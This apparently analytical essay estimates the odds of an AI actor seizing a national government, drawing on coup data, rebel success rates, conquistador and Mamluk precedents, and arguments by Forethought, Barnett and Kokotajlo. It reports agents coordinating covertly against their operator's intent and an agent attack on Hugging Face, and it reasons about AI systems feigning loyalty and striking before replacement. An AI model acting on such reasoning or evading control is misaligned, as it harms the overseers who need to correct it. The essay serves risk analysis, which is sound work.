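States would have good reasons to be wary of sponsoring an AI actor. A state that lends an army to rebels can usually expect them to stay within one country, but an AI actor it strengthened might turn on it next. The revolutionary socialists of the Cold War are a partial parallel, since governments may have fought them harder for threatening the whole existing order. An AI actor might threaten every government's order at once. But a state losing a war might take the risk, or might not realise that the system it was using had aims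 of its own.

An AI actor would also find it hard to gain legitimacy. Civilians in Uganda protected rebels when relatives told them that the cause was just, and many of the protesters who brought down Nepal's government in 2025 backed a former chief justice to replace it. An AI actor has no relatives, home region or record in public life. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This is some evidence that people do not automatically reject what an AI writes, but they might accept its argument about a tax and still refuse to be ruled by it.

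An AI could gain public support by working through a popular human politician, but the public would be loyal to the politician, who might decide to switch the AI off after winning. Revolutionary coalitions often break up after they win, and there is no obvious reason this partnership would be more stable.

The strongest potential advantage of an AI actor is survival after failure. Capturing a rebel leader can end a rebellion, but ending the threat from an AI actor for good would require finding and stopping every copy. The July incident gives a hint of how attempts might recur after a failure. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July when it replaced the system that agents had used to communicate. It restarted its experiments the next day, and by 8 July new agents had independently set up another board, although no organisation had survived from the first.

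That recurrence required OpenAI to run more agents, so it is evidence of what happens when an operator restarts its agents without removing the underlying tendency. It doesn't show that an AI actor could keep itself running against its operator's wishes. An operator that understood the problem could retrain the model or stop using it.

Shared faults also make repeated attempts less valuable. An actor with a 2.5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and a 90% chance of getting to try again after each failure, would eventually succeed about 20% of the time if its odds never changed. If defenders learned enough from each failure to halve the odds of the next attempt, that total would fall to about 4.5%. Human governments can learn from rebellions, as Museveni's did in Uganda, and they would probably learn faster from an opponent whose members all had the same weaknesses.

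### Whether AI labour could replace human cooperation

All of these comparisons assume that an AI actor would need people. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove that need. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Seizing and keeping power has always required many people. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to administer and workers have to keep the economy going.
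2. Those people can refuse, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been an important check on would-be rulers.
3. AI systems that surpass the best human experts, together with capable robots, could do all of this work.
4. Their designers could make these systems loyal to one person, openly or in secret.
5. Whoever controlled enough of them could therefore seize power without human support, and strikes or civil disobedience afterwards might have little effect.

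A coup wouldn't require automating the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

The paper's main concern is that a head of state, general or company executive would use AI in this way. But the AI systems that carried out such a coup might only appear loyal, and might later take power for themselves. The same reasoning would apply to an AI actor that controlled a robotic army without any human leader.

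If the argument is right, the human record becomes a much worse guide. Nonviolent campaigns win partly because soldiers have friends in the crowd, which robots would not. The counterrevolutions Clarke studied depended on officers who had kept their commands. If machines replaced these people, the odds of success would depend mainly on who controlled the machines.

The argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when the paper appeared, and on armies and governments having deployed it widely. The paper estimates that a leading AI project could run between one and ten billion human-level copies by 2030 if AI comes to use computation as efficiently as the human brain. It also cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Existing military systems, according to the paper, were neither autonomous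 enough nor widespread enough for hacking them to enable a coup.

The need for human cooperation might last longer than the argument suggests. People would first have to buy the machines, install them and put them in charge, so an AI actor would depend on human decisions until automation was well advanced. Legislators and generals could halt the process at any stage. According to the argument, military competition would push them to continue anyway, which is plausible, particularly during a war.

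Partial automation may also leave people with more power than their share of the work suggests. If ten services are essential to a government and machines run nine of them, the people who run the tenth can still stop the government from functioning. Chips, power stations and spare parts also depend on long supply chains that cross many borders. An AI actor could seize a capital without controlling all of these supply chains, but it would have trouble holding power for years.

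AI systems might also refuse to cooperate with a plot. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. In the earlier example of ten key positions, if each model has a 20% chance of cooperating, replacing one model with three unrelated ones lowers the chance that all of them cooperate from 20% to 0.8%. This protection would be much weaker if the suppliers trained their models in similar ways or used one company's AI to design them all.

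Foreign governments would also limit a ruler who no longer needed his own citizens, because they would have their own armies and AI systems. Saudi and Emirati forces helped save Bahrain's monarchy in 2011, and outsiders could also intervene against an AI actor. Foreign governments would be much less of an obstacle if one country's AI were far ahead of everyone else's.

The argument that people could stop an AI actor by refusing to obey is less convincing. Mass noncooperation works because rulers need taxes, labour and soldiers, and full automation would remove that need.

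Automation would also close off some routes to power. Most rebels who lack a strong army have to win over part of the government's army. If machines replaced soldiers, an AI actor outside the army would have no soldiers to win over, unless the machines already ran on copies of it or it could gain control of them. Automation therefore raises the chances of whoever controls the military systems and lowers everyone else's. An estimate of an AI actor's chances has to specify whether the actor controls those systems at the start and how much of the army has already been automated.

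### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, doubts that any single AI system would get far enough ahead for this to happen. He objects to treating "the AI" as one agent. A billion copies of a model would be a huge population, and staging a coup is mainly a problem of coordination, which large populations find difficult. His case has three main parts:

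- **Rivals:** many AI systems of similar power will probably exist at once, with different developers, training and aims. Wealth, company revenue and national power are all very unevenly distributed, but it is rare for one holder to have more than 80% of the total.
- **Gradual change:** the ability of AI systems to coordinate will increase over time, so people should see power becoming concentrated and have a chance to respond.
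- **Cheaper alternatives:** war is wasteful and risky. An AI system could pursue most goals by trading, accumulating property and working within the law, as ambitious people usually do.

Barnett's argument, which draws on a comparison with wealth and national power, is stronger against an AI actor conquering the world than against one seizing a state. No state controls 80% of the world's military force, but most governments control nearly all the organised force on their own territory, and whoever takes over the government inherits that control.

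In the July incident, copies of two different models cooperated even though OpenAI had intended every agent to work alone, so separate training doesn't guarantee rivalry. But both models came from the same company and faced the same test, and systems working for competing companies or hostile governments would have much less reason to help each other.

The best reply is that an AI system might have an advantage it expects to lose, because its developers are about to replace it or learn to control it better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 60% chance of winning a conflict this year but would have only a 10% chance next year. It would want a deal worth at least as much as its 60% chance. Humans could promise that, but the AI system would know that next year they would be strong enough to break the promise.

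Fearon and Laitin see the same problem in civil wars, and it explains how wars can happen even though they are wasteful. It would also be hard to transfer a large share of power to AI systems quickly, even if everyone agreed to it, because elections and property law weren't designed for voters or owners that can be copied. Barnett considers this a stronger argument for a sudden takeover than the others.

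He proposes giving AI systems legal rights and a place in existing institutions, so that they have more to lose from a revolt. That could help if the rights were secure and arrived early enough. But a government could revoke the property rights it had granted, and an AI system that had legally become very wealthy would be an obvious target. The more it relied on force to protect its property, the harder it would be for people to tell it apart from a system preparing to seize power.

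Even a temporary advantage has to be large enough to defeat the government and all the rival AI systems that would prefer the existing order. Barnett's objection gives good reason to lower the estimate for any particular AI system, but less reason to lower the chance that some AI system takes power. If five equally strong systems each had a 2% chance of success and only one could win, the chance that one of them took power would be 10%. The 2% estimate would be relevant to a company assessing its own model, but a citizen who wanted humans to stay in charge would care about the combined 10%.

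## Choosing comparison cases and working out an estimate for an AI actor

Coup plotters succeed about half the time, while new armed groups take over a state perhaps 2% to 6% of the time. An estimate for an AI actor therefore depends heavily on whether it resembles an officer who already commands troops or a rebel who has to recruit them. In the worked example below, which uses several invented inputs, an AI actor outside the state has just under a 1% chance per attempt, and one inside the armed forces has about 28%. With a hundred attempts, the outsider's chance of succeeding at least once could rise above 50%, but only if defenders learned nothing from its failures.

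### Coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Of 457 attempts in 94 countries, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 46% in the Middle East to 56% in Asia, except in Europe, where only 4 of 12 attempts succeeded.

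Newer data give much the same rate. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a University of Illinois dataset covering 1945 to early 2026, has 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54%. Powell and Thyne still update their list, which had 245 successful coups by 2024, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses their data. On their website, they have provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and they warn of substantial revisions to come. ThisDay's *Why Government by Coup d’État is Recidivist in Africa* (2026) reports that presidential forces and Russian-backed troops defeated the Niger attempt.

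Coup attempts have become rarer, but their success rate has not fallen much. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, there were around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year after 2010.

The 50% rate leaves out plots that never became attempts. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours because the press often misses real ones and governments invent others to justify repression. The Cline Center does record conspiracies that the authorities thwarted, and its 281 cases allow a rough correction:

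| Conspiracies added to the 880 attempts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 472 of 880 | 54% |
| Half of the 281, if governments invented the rest | 472 of about 1,020 | 46% |
| All 281 | 472 of 1,161 | 41% |
| Twice 281, if as many again went unrecorded | 472 of 1,442 | 33% |

Even the last row omits officers who considered a coup and decided against it. Failure can mean prison or death, so insiders mostly act when they think they have a good chance. The published success rate is therefore higher than the rate for everyone who wanted to take power.

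*Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, offers the best-known explanation of why some coups succeed. It draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each officer mainly wants to do what the other officers will do. According to a review in War on the Rocks, he rejects the idea that coups are like battles, which the stronger side wins, or like elections, in which soldiers back the side they prefer.

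Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer loses 20 points by joining a coup that fails and 10 by opposing one that succeeds. He does better by joining if he thinks the coup has more than a two-thirds chance of success, whatever he thinks of the president. If every officer reasons this way, a coup succeeds when enough of them expect it to. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that people caught up in a coup can rarely tell how it is going, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Plotters therefore try to make victory look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact".

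Singh groups coups by whether the plotters came from the top, middle or bottom of the military (Lawfare). Australian Outlook reports that higher-ranking plotters were much more likely to succeed. This fits his theory, since officers are more likely to believe that the rest of the army will follow a general than a sergeant.

Coups resemble an AI attempt if the AI system already has a place in the chain of command, because the plotter doesn't have to build a force. But human plotters also have rank, personal ties and colleagues who expect others to obey the plotters. An AI actor outside the armed forces has none of these, so the 50% success rate would badly overstate its chances. Seven days in power is also a very low standard of success for an actor that wants to keep control permanently.

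### Conquest by small forces

Some outsiders have taken over states without starting from inside them. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three European conquerors to argue that an AI wouldn't need overwhelming resources or godlike technology:

| Leader | European force | Target | Local allies | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 at landing and 1,000 at the final assault | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Smallpox, during the war |
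| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 | The Inca Empire, which was larger still | Some Inca generals and a puppet emperor | Plague and a civil war, before he arrived |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | Factions in local conflicts | None that mattered |

Local allies did most of the fighting in Mexico. The Spanish made up only about 0.5% to 1.2% of the army in the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. They led a huge coalition of people who already resented Aztec rule, so it is misleading to say that 1,000 men conquered an empire. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies. Kokotajlo thinks an AI takeover could look similar, with a human faction winning by following the advice of AI systems that end up ruling it.

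Epidemics are the main point of dispute. After Matthew Barnett and others objected that disease had weakened the Aztecs and Incas, Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew that limit after reading three long histories, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says his overall view hasn't changed. His best evidence is Albuquerque, who succeeded without the help of plague or civil war. But Albuquerque wanted to hold ports rather than rule the empires behind them, so none of the three cases is a conquest of an empire free of epidemics.

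Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors had better technology, strategy and diplomacy than their opponents, but not by much. He attributes their skill in strategy and diplomacy to experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking ports around Africa for more than a century. If he is right, the cases support Reed's view that practice matters. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might get the same benefits from greater intelligence, but the three cases can't test this, because he doesn't claim that the Europeans were more intelligent than their opponents.

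Kokotajlo denies choosing only the successes, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and that nobody had failed to conquer others like them. But some expeditions against smaller targets did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four survived. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513. There appears to be no complete list of such expeditions, so we can't calculate their success rate.

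The conquests share one important feature with a possible AI attempt: a newcomer with a modest advantage who knows how to exploit other people's quarrels. But the Aztecs and Incas knew almost nothing about the Spanish when they arrived, whereas AI developers build their systems, can test them before release and normally control the computers they run on.

### Armed servants who overthrew their masters

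The Mamluks of Egypt are a closer match in this respect, because the rulers they overthrew had bought and trained them. Mamluks were mostly Turkic boys whom Muslim rulers acquired as slaves, converted to Islam, trained for years as soldiers and then freed. A Mamluk's sons couldn't inherit his status, and his land went back to the state when he died, so it was hard for a Mamluk family to build up power.

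In the 1240s, Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought about a thousand Mamluks and housed them together on an island in the Nile. They helped defeat a French crusade in 1250, shortly after he died. His son Turanshah then threatened to remove the senior Mamluks, and in May 1250 they killed him. Mamluks ruled Egypt for the next 267 years and took control of recruiting and training their own successors.

People who worry about AI see parallels with the Mamluks, whose rulers trained them to be loyal and limited their power. The Mamluks behaved loyally for years, then revolted when a new ruler threatened to replace them. The case shows that long obedience is weak evidence of permanent loyalty. But the Mamluks were already the best troops in the country, with their own weapons, horses and commanders. An AI system that writes software has been similarly trained to obey but has no comparable force.

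The Mamluks also don't provide a separate base rate. Under Powell and Thyne's rules, killing Turanshah and taking over the government would be a coup, and the case is famous because it succeeded so completely. Two other enslaved corps left the ruling dynasty in place. The Turkic guards of the Abbasid caliphs killed one caliph in 861 and dominated several others, and the Ottoman Janissaries deposed several sultans before Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826. Someone estimating how often armed servants revolt would also have to count the many corps that stayed loyal.

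### Freitas-Groff's classes

The most systematic attempt to collect reference classes for AI draws mostly on cases outside politics. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff asks how often events comparable to the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) cause extinction, and how large a share of the world's resources a newcomer usually captures. Where the table has two figures, the first is an ordinary weighted average and the second is a geometric mean of the odds, which is much less sensitive to a few very high estimates.

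| Class | Extinction within 50 years | Share of resources, or chance of transforming the world | What it shares with AI | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 6.7%; 0.5% | 6.0%; 0.01% | A newcomer with greater abilities | Other animals didn't design the newcomer |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005%; 0.0004% | None given | Serious arguments that it could kill everyone | Asteroids and supernovas have no aims |
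| Earlier inventions | 3.9%; 2.8% | 14%; 9% | A new technology with large effects | Earlier inventions had no aims |
| AI systems so far | 0.07%; 0.14% | 31%; 56% | The same kind of technology | Very few deaths from which to extrapolate |
| Faulty products | 2.3%; 0.06% | None given | Harm that the maker didn't intend | Makers can usually recall a product |
| Governments and companies | None given | 20%; 29% | Many minds acting together | They consist of people |

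Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to new species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the other classes. The average estimate of the chance of extinction by 2070 is between about 0.03% and 4%, depending on the method, and the full range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The average estimate of the share of human resources that AGI would control is 16% to 26%, with a range of 5% to 60%. At least one of the figures behind these averages seems to be wrong. The 31% for AI's share of the economy is lower than the smallest estimate in its group, 34%, and a properly weighted average can't be lower than the smallest estimate it includes.

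The result for new species depends mostly on the denominator. About half of the world's species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. Freitas-Groff sometimes uses this 50% directly and sometimes divides it by the number of living great ape species (eight, giving 6%) or primate species (450, giving 0.1%). Dividing makes sense if AGI is like a typical intelligent species, since no other ape has caused such extinctions. But as Freitas-Groff acknowledges, people who worry about AGI expect it to be more capable than humans, so for them the human case is the most relevant.

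No earlier invention has caused human extinction, which makes it hard to estimate the chance that the next one will. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard prior that assumes almost nothing, under which *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions imply a chance of 1/(2*n* + 2) for the next one. Ten inventions give 1 in 22, or 4.5%. The same formula applied to Lewis's 16 Ugandan rebel groups, none of which took power, gives 1 in 34, or 2.9%. With no cases, it gives 50%, which is roughly where an estimate for AI actors would start if human history were irrelevant. That 50% comes from a lack of data, so it isn't evidence of danger.

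The 16% to 26% is not the probability of a takeover, because neither of Freitas-Groff's outcomes is a seizure of power. An AI actor could take over a state without killing everyone, and AI systems could run a quarter of the economy while following their owners' instructions.

Freitas-Groff also discusses the complaint that this kind of forecasting turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps offering comparisons that suit it. The reply is that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that seeing which class someone relies on is informative. That is a fair defence of the method, but the results vary so widely that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of class.

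### A worked estimate

An estimate first requires a definition of success. Here, an AI actor succeeds if it takes control of a national government against the wishes of that government and of its own operators, and keeps control for a year. Taking over the world is a different event, and none of the reference classes contains a case of it. If, purely for illustration, an AI actor that controlled one state had a 10% chance of going on to control the rest, its chance of taking over the world would be a tenth of its chance of taking over one state.

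The estimate starts from the success rate of new armed groups. They are the best match for an AI actor outside the state, because they also begin with little force and a government that wants to stop them. The lower half of the 2% to 6% range seems more likely, so the example uses 3%. Mass campaigns have done better, with about a third succeeding since 2010, but they begin with a large population that wants change, and someone other than the instigator often ends up in power.

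The estimator then adjusts for what an AI actor has and lacks. This is easiest with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 3% chance is odds of about 0.031. Each adjustment multiplies the odds, and the final probability is the final odds divided by one plus the final odds.

| Input | Value used | Range tried | Resulting chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 3% | 2% to 6% | 0.6% to 1.8% |
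| The target is a rich state | × 0.25 | × 0.1 to × 1 | 0.3% to 3.4% |
| It can copy itself and coordinate the copies | × 3 | × 1 to × 10 | 0.3% to 2.8% |
| It is unusually persuasive | × 1.5 | × 1 to × 3 | 0.6% to 1.7% |
| It has no troops, territory or legitimacy | × 0.5 | × 0.2 to × 1 | 0.3% to 1.7% |
| Other people can switch off its computers | × 0.5 | × 0.1 to × 1 | 0.2% to 1.7% |

Only two of these values are based on data. The 3% comes from the counts of armed groups, and the 0.25 comes from Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan's regression, in which three doublings of national income cut the odds of a rebel victory to about a quarter. The other four multipliers, and the ranges for all five, are illustrations. Together, the five multipliers reduce the odds to 28% of their starting value, which gives a chance of about 0.9% per attempt.

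When the chance is this small, it changes almost in proportion to each multiplier, so the adjustments with the widest ranges matter most. Here those are copying, the strength of the target state and the risk of a shutdown. The estimate is 0.004% with every input at its least favourable value and 66% with every input at its most favourable. All six inputs are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction, but the spread shows that the 0.9% estimate is very imprecise.

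The multipliers also overlap. A rich state is probably better at finding and shutting down computers, so separate penalties for the state's strength and the shutdown risk may count the same obstacle twice. Removing the shutdown penalty would raise the estimate to 1.7%.

The choice of reference class, which depends on the AI actor's starting position, affects the estimate more than any one multiplier. If armies had already given the AI actor command over troops or weapons, the coup rate would be a better starting point than the rate for armed groups. Starting from the 41% coup rate that includes conspiracies, removing the penalty for having no troops and keeping the other illustrative multipliers gives 28%. That figure is even rougher, because the income adjustment comes from civil wars.

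All these figures are conditional on an AI actor making an attempt. If the chance of an attempt were 20%, again as an illustration, the 0.9% would fall to about 0.2%.

### Repeated attempts

Many AI actors might try, or one might try many times. If the attempts were independent, the formula used earlier for human organisations, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, would give these chances of at least one success:

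| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |

If each attempt has the estimated 0.9% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. Assuming independence, the number of attempts affects the result more than any other input in the example.

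The estimate depends on what counts as a separate attempt. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but they worked together, so it was one attempt. Treating each agent as a separate attempt with a 1% chance of success would imply a 99.9% chance that at least one would succeed. Similarly, when Freitas-Groff treated every AI company, patent or publication as a separate source of risk, the estimate of extinction risk rose by a factor of ten to a hundred. Freitas-Groff calls the assumption that these sources are independent unrealistic.

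Attempts can't be treated as independent, partly because nobody knows the true chance of success. Suppose there is a 10% probability that governments have a weakness that gives each attempt a 10% chance, and that without this weakness every attempt fails. A single attempt then has a 1% chance overall, but even a million attempts can't raise the total above 10%. Copies of one model are especially likely to share a fault that makes all their attempts fail.

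Failures also change what happens next. The following illustrations all begin with a 1% chance on the first attempt:

| Assumption | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts are independent | 9.6% | 63% |
| Attempts can work only if governments share a weakness, as above | 6.5% | 10% |
| Each failure cuts the next attempt's odds by a tenth | 6.3% | 9.6% |
| Each failure halves the next attempt's odds | 2.0% | 2.0% |
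| Each failure has a 50% chance of ending all further attempts | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Each failure raises the next attempt's odds by a tenth | 15% | Nearly 100% |

So 100 attempts could give anything from a 2% chance of success to near certainty, depending on whether the defenders or the attackers learn faster. History has examples of both, with Museveni's government in Uganda as the defender that learned faster and the Bolsheviks in Russia as the attackers that did. Defenders against an AI system have a strong advantage if they can retrain or withdraw the model after one failed attempt. They lose much of that advantage if the attempt goes unnoticed, or if companies and governments don't tell each other what happened.

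Coups offer some direct evidence that attempts are not independent of each other. About seven in ten African countries that have had one successful coup go on to have another, according to allAfrica's *Mali*, and the median gap between coups gets shorter with each one. Weak states may have more coups, or each coup may weaken the state further. Either way, an average rate across all countries would understate the risk in some places and overstate it in others. The same would be true of AI attempts if some governments or companies were much easier to defeat than others.

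### What rare successes and famous ones can support

The poor record of new armed groups is good evidence against the idea that human-level intelligence is enough to take over a state. It is weaker evidence that an AI actor would fail, because an AI actor might avoid some of the obstacles that rebels face. For example, many rebel groups collapse early because civilians inform the government about them, but copies of an AI might not inform on each other. The higher estimate of success for new groups, 6%, is based on the assumption that only a quarter of them grow into a full insurgency. If they all did, and then won at the same rate, 24% would succeed. Even then, an AI actor would need some further advantage over an army to do better than that.

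A low chance of success per attempt can also add up over many attempts, and a 1% chance of losing a national government is a serious risk. The rebels' record is an even poorer guide to AI systems much more capable than people, because no rebel group has had that advantage.

Even if small forces rarely succeeded, there would be a few cases like those of Cortés, Pizarro and the Mamluks, who took over states that looked much stronger than they were. The case for alarm starts from these cases. If small forces made 300 attempts and each had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 58% chance of at least three successes. Historians would write about the successes and mostly forget the failures.

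Kokotajlo's best answer is that his three conquerors came from the same small region within a few decades, which is unlikely to be luck. This is persuasive evidence that Spain and Portugal had a real advantage. But if one shared advantage explains all three conquests, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. They support a high estimate for an AI actor only if it would have a similar advantage over its opponents, who would probably have advanced AI systems of their own.
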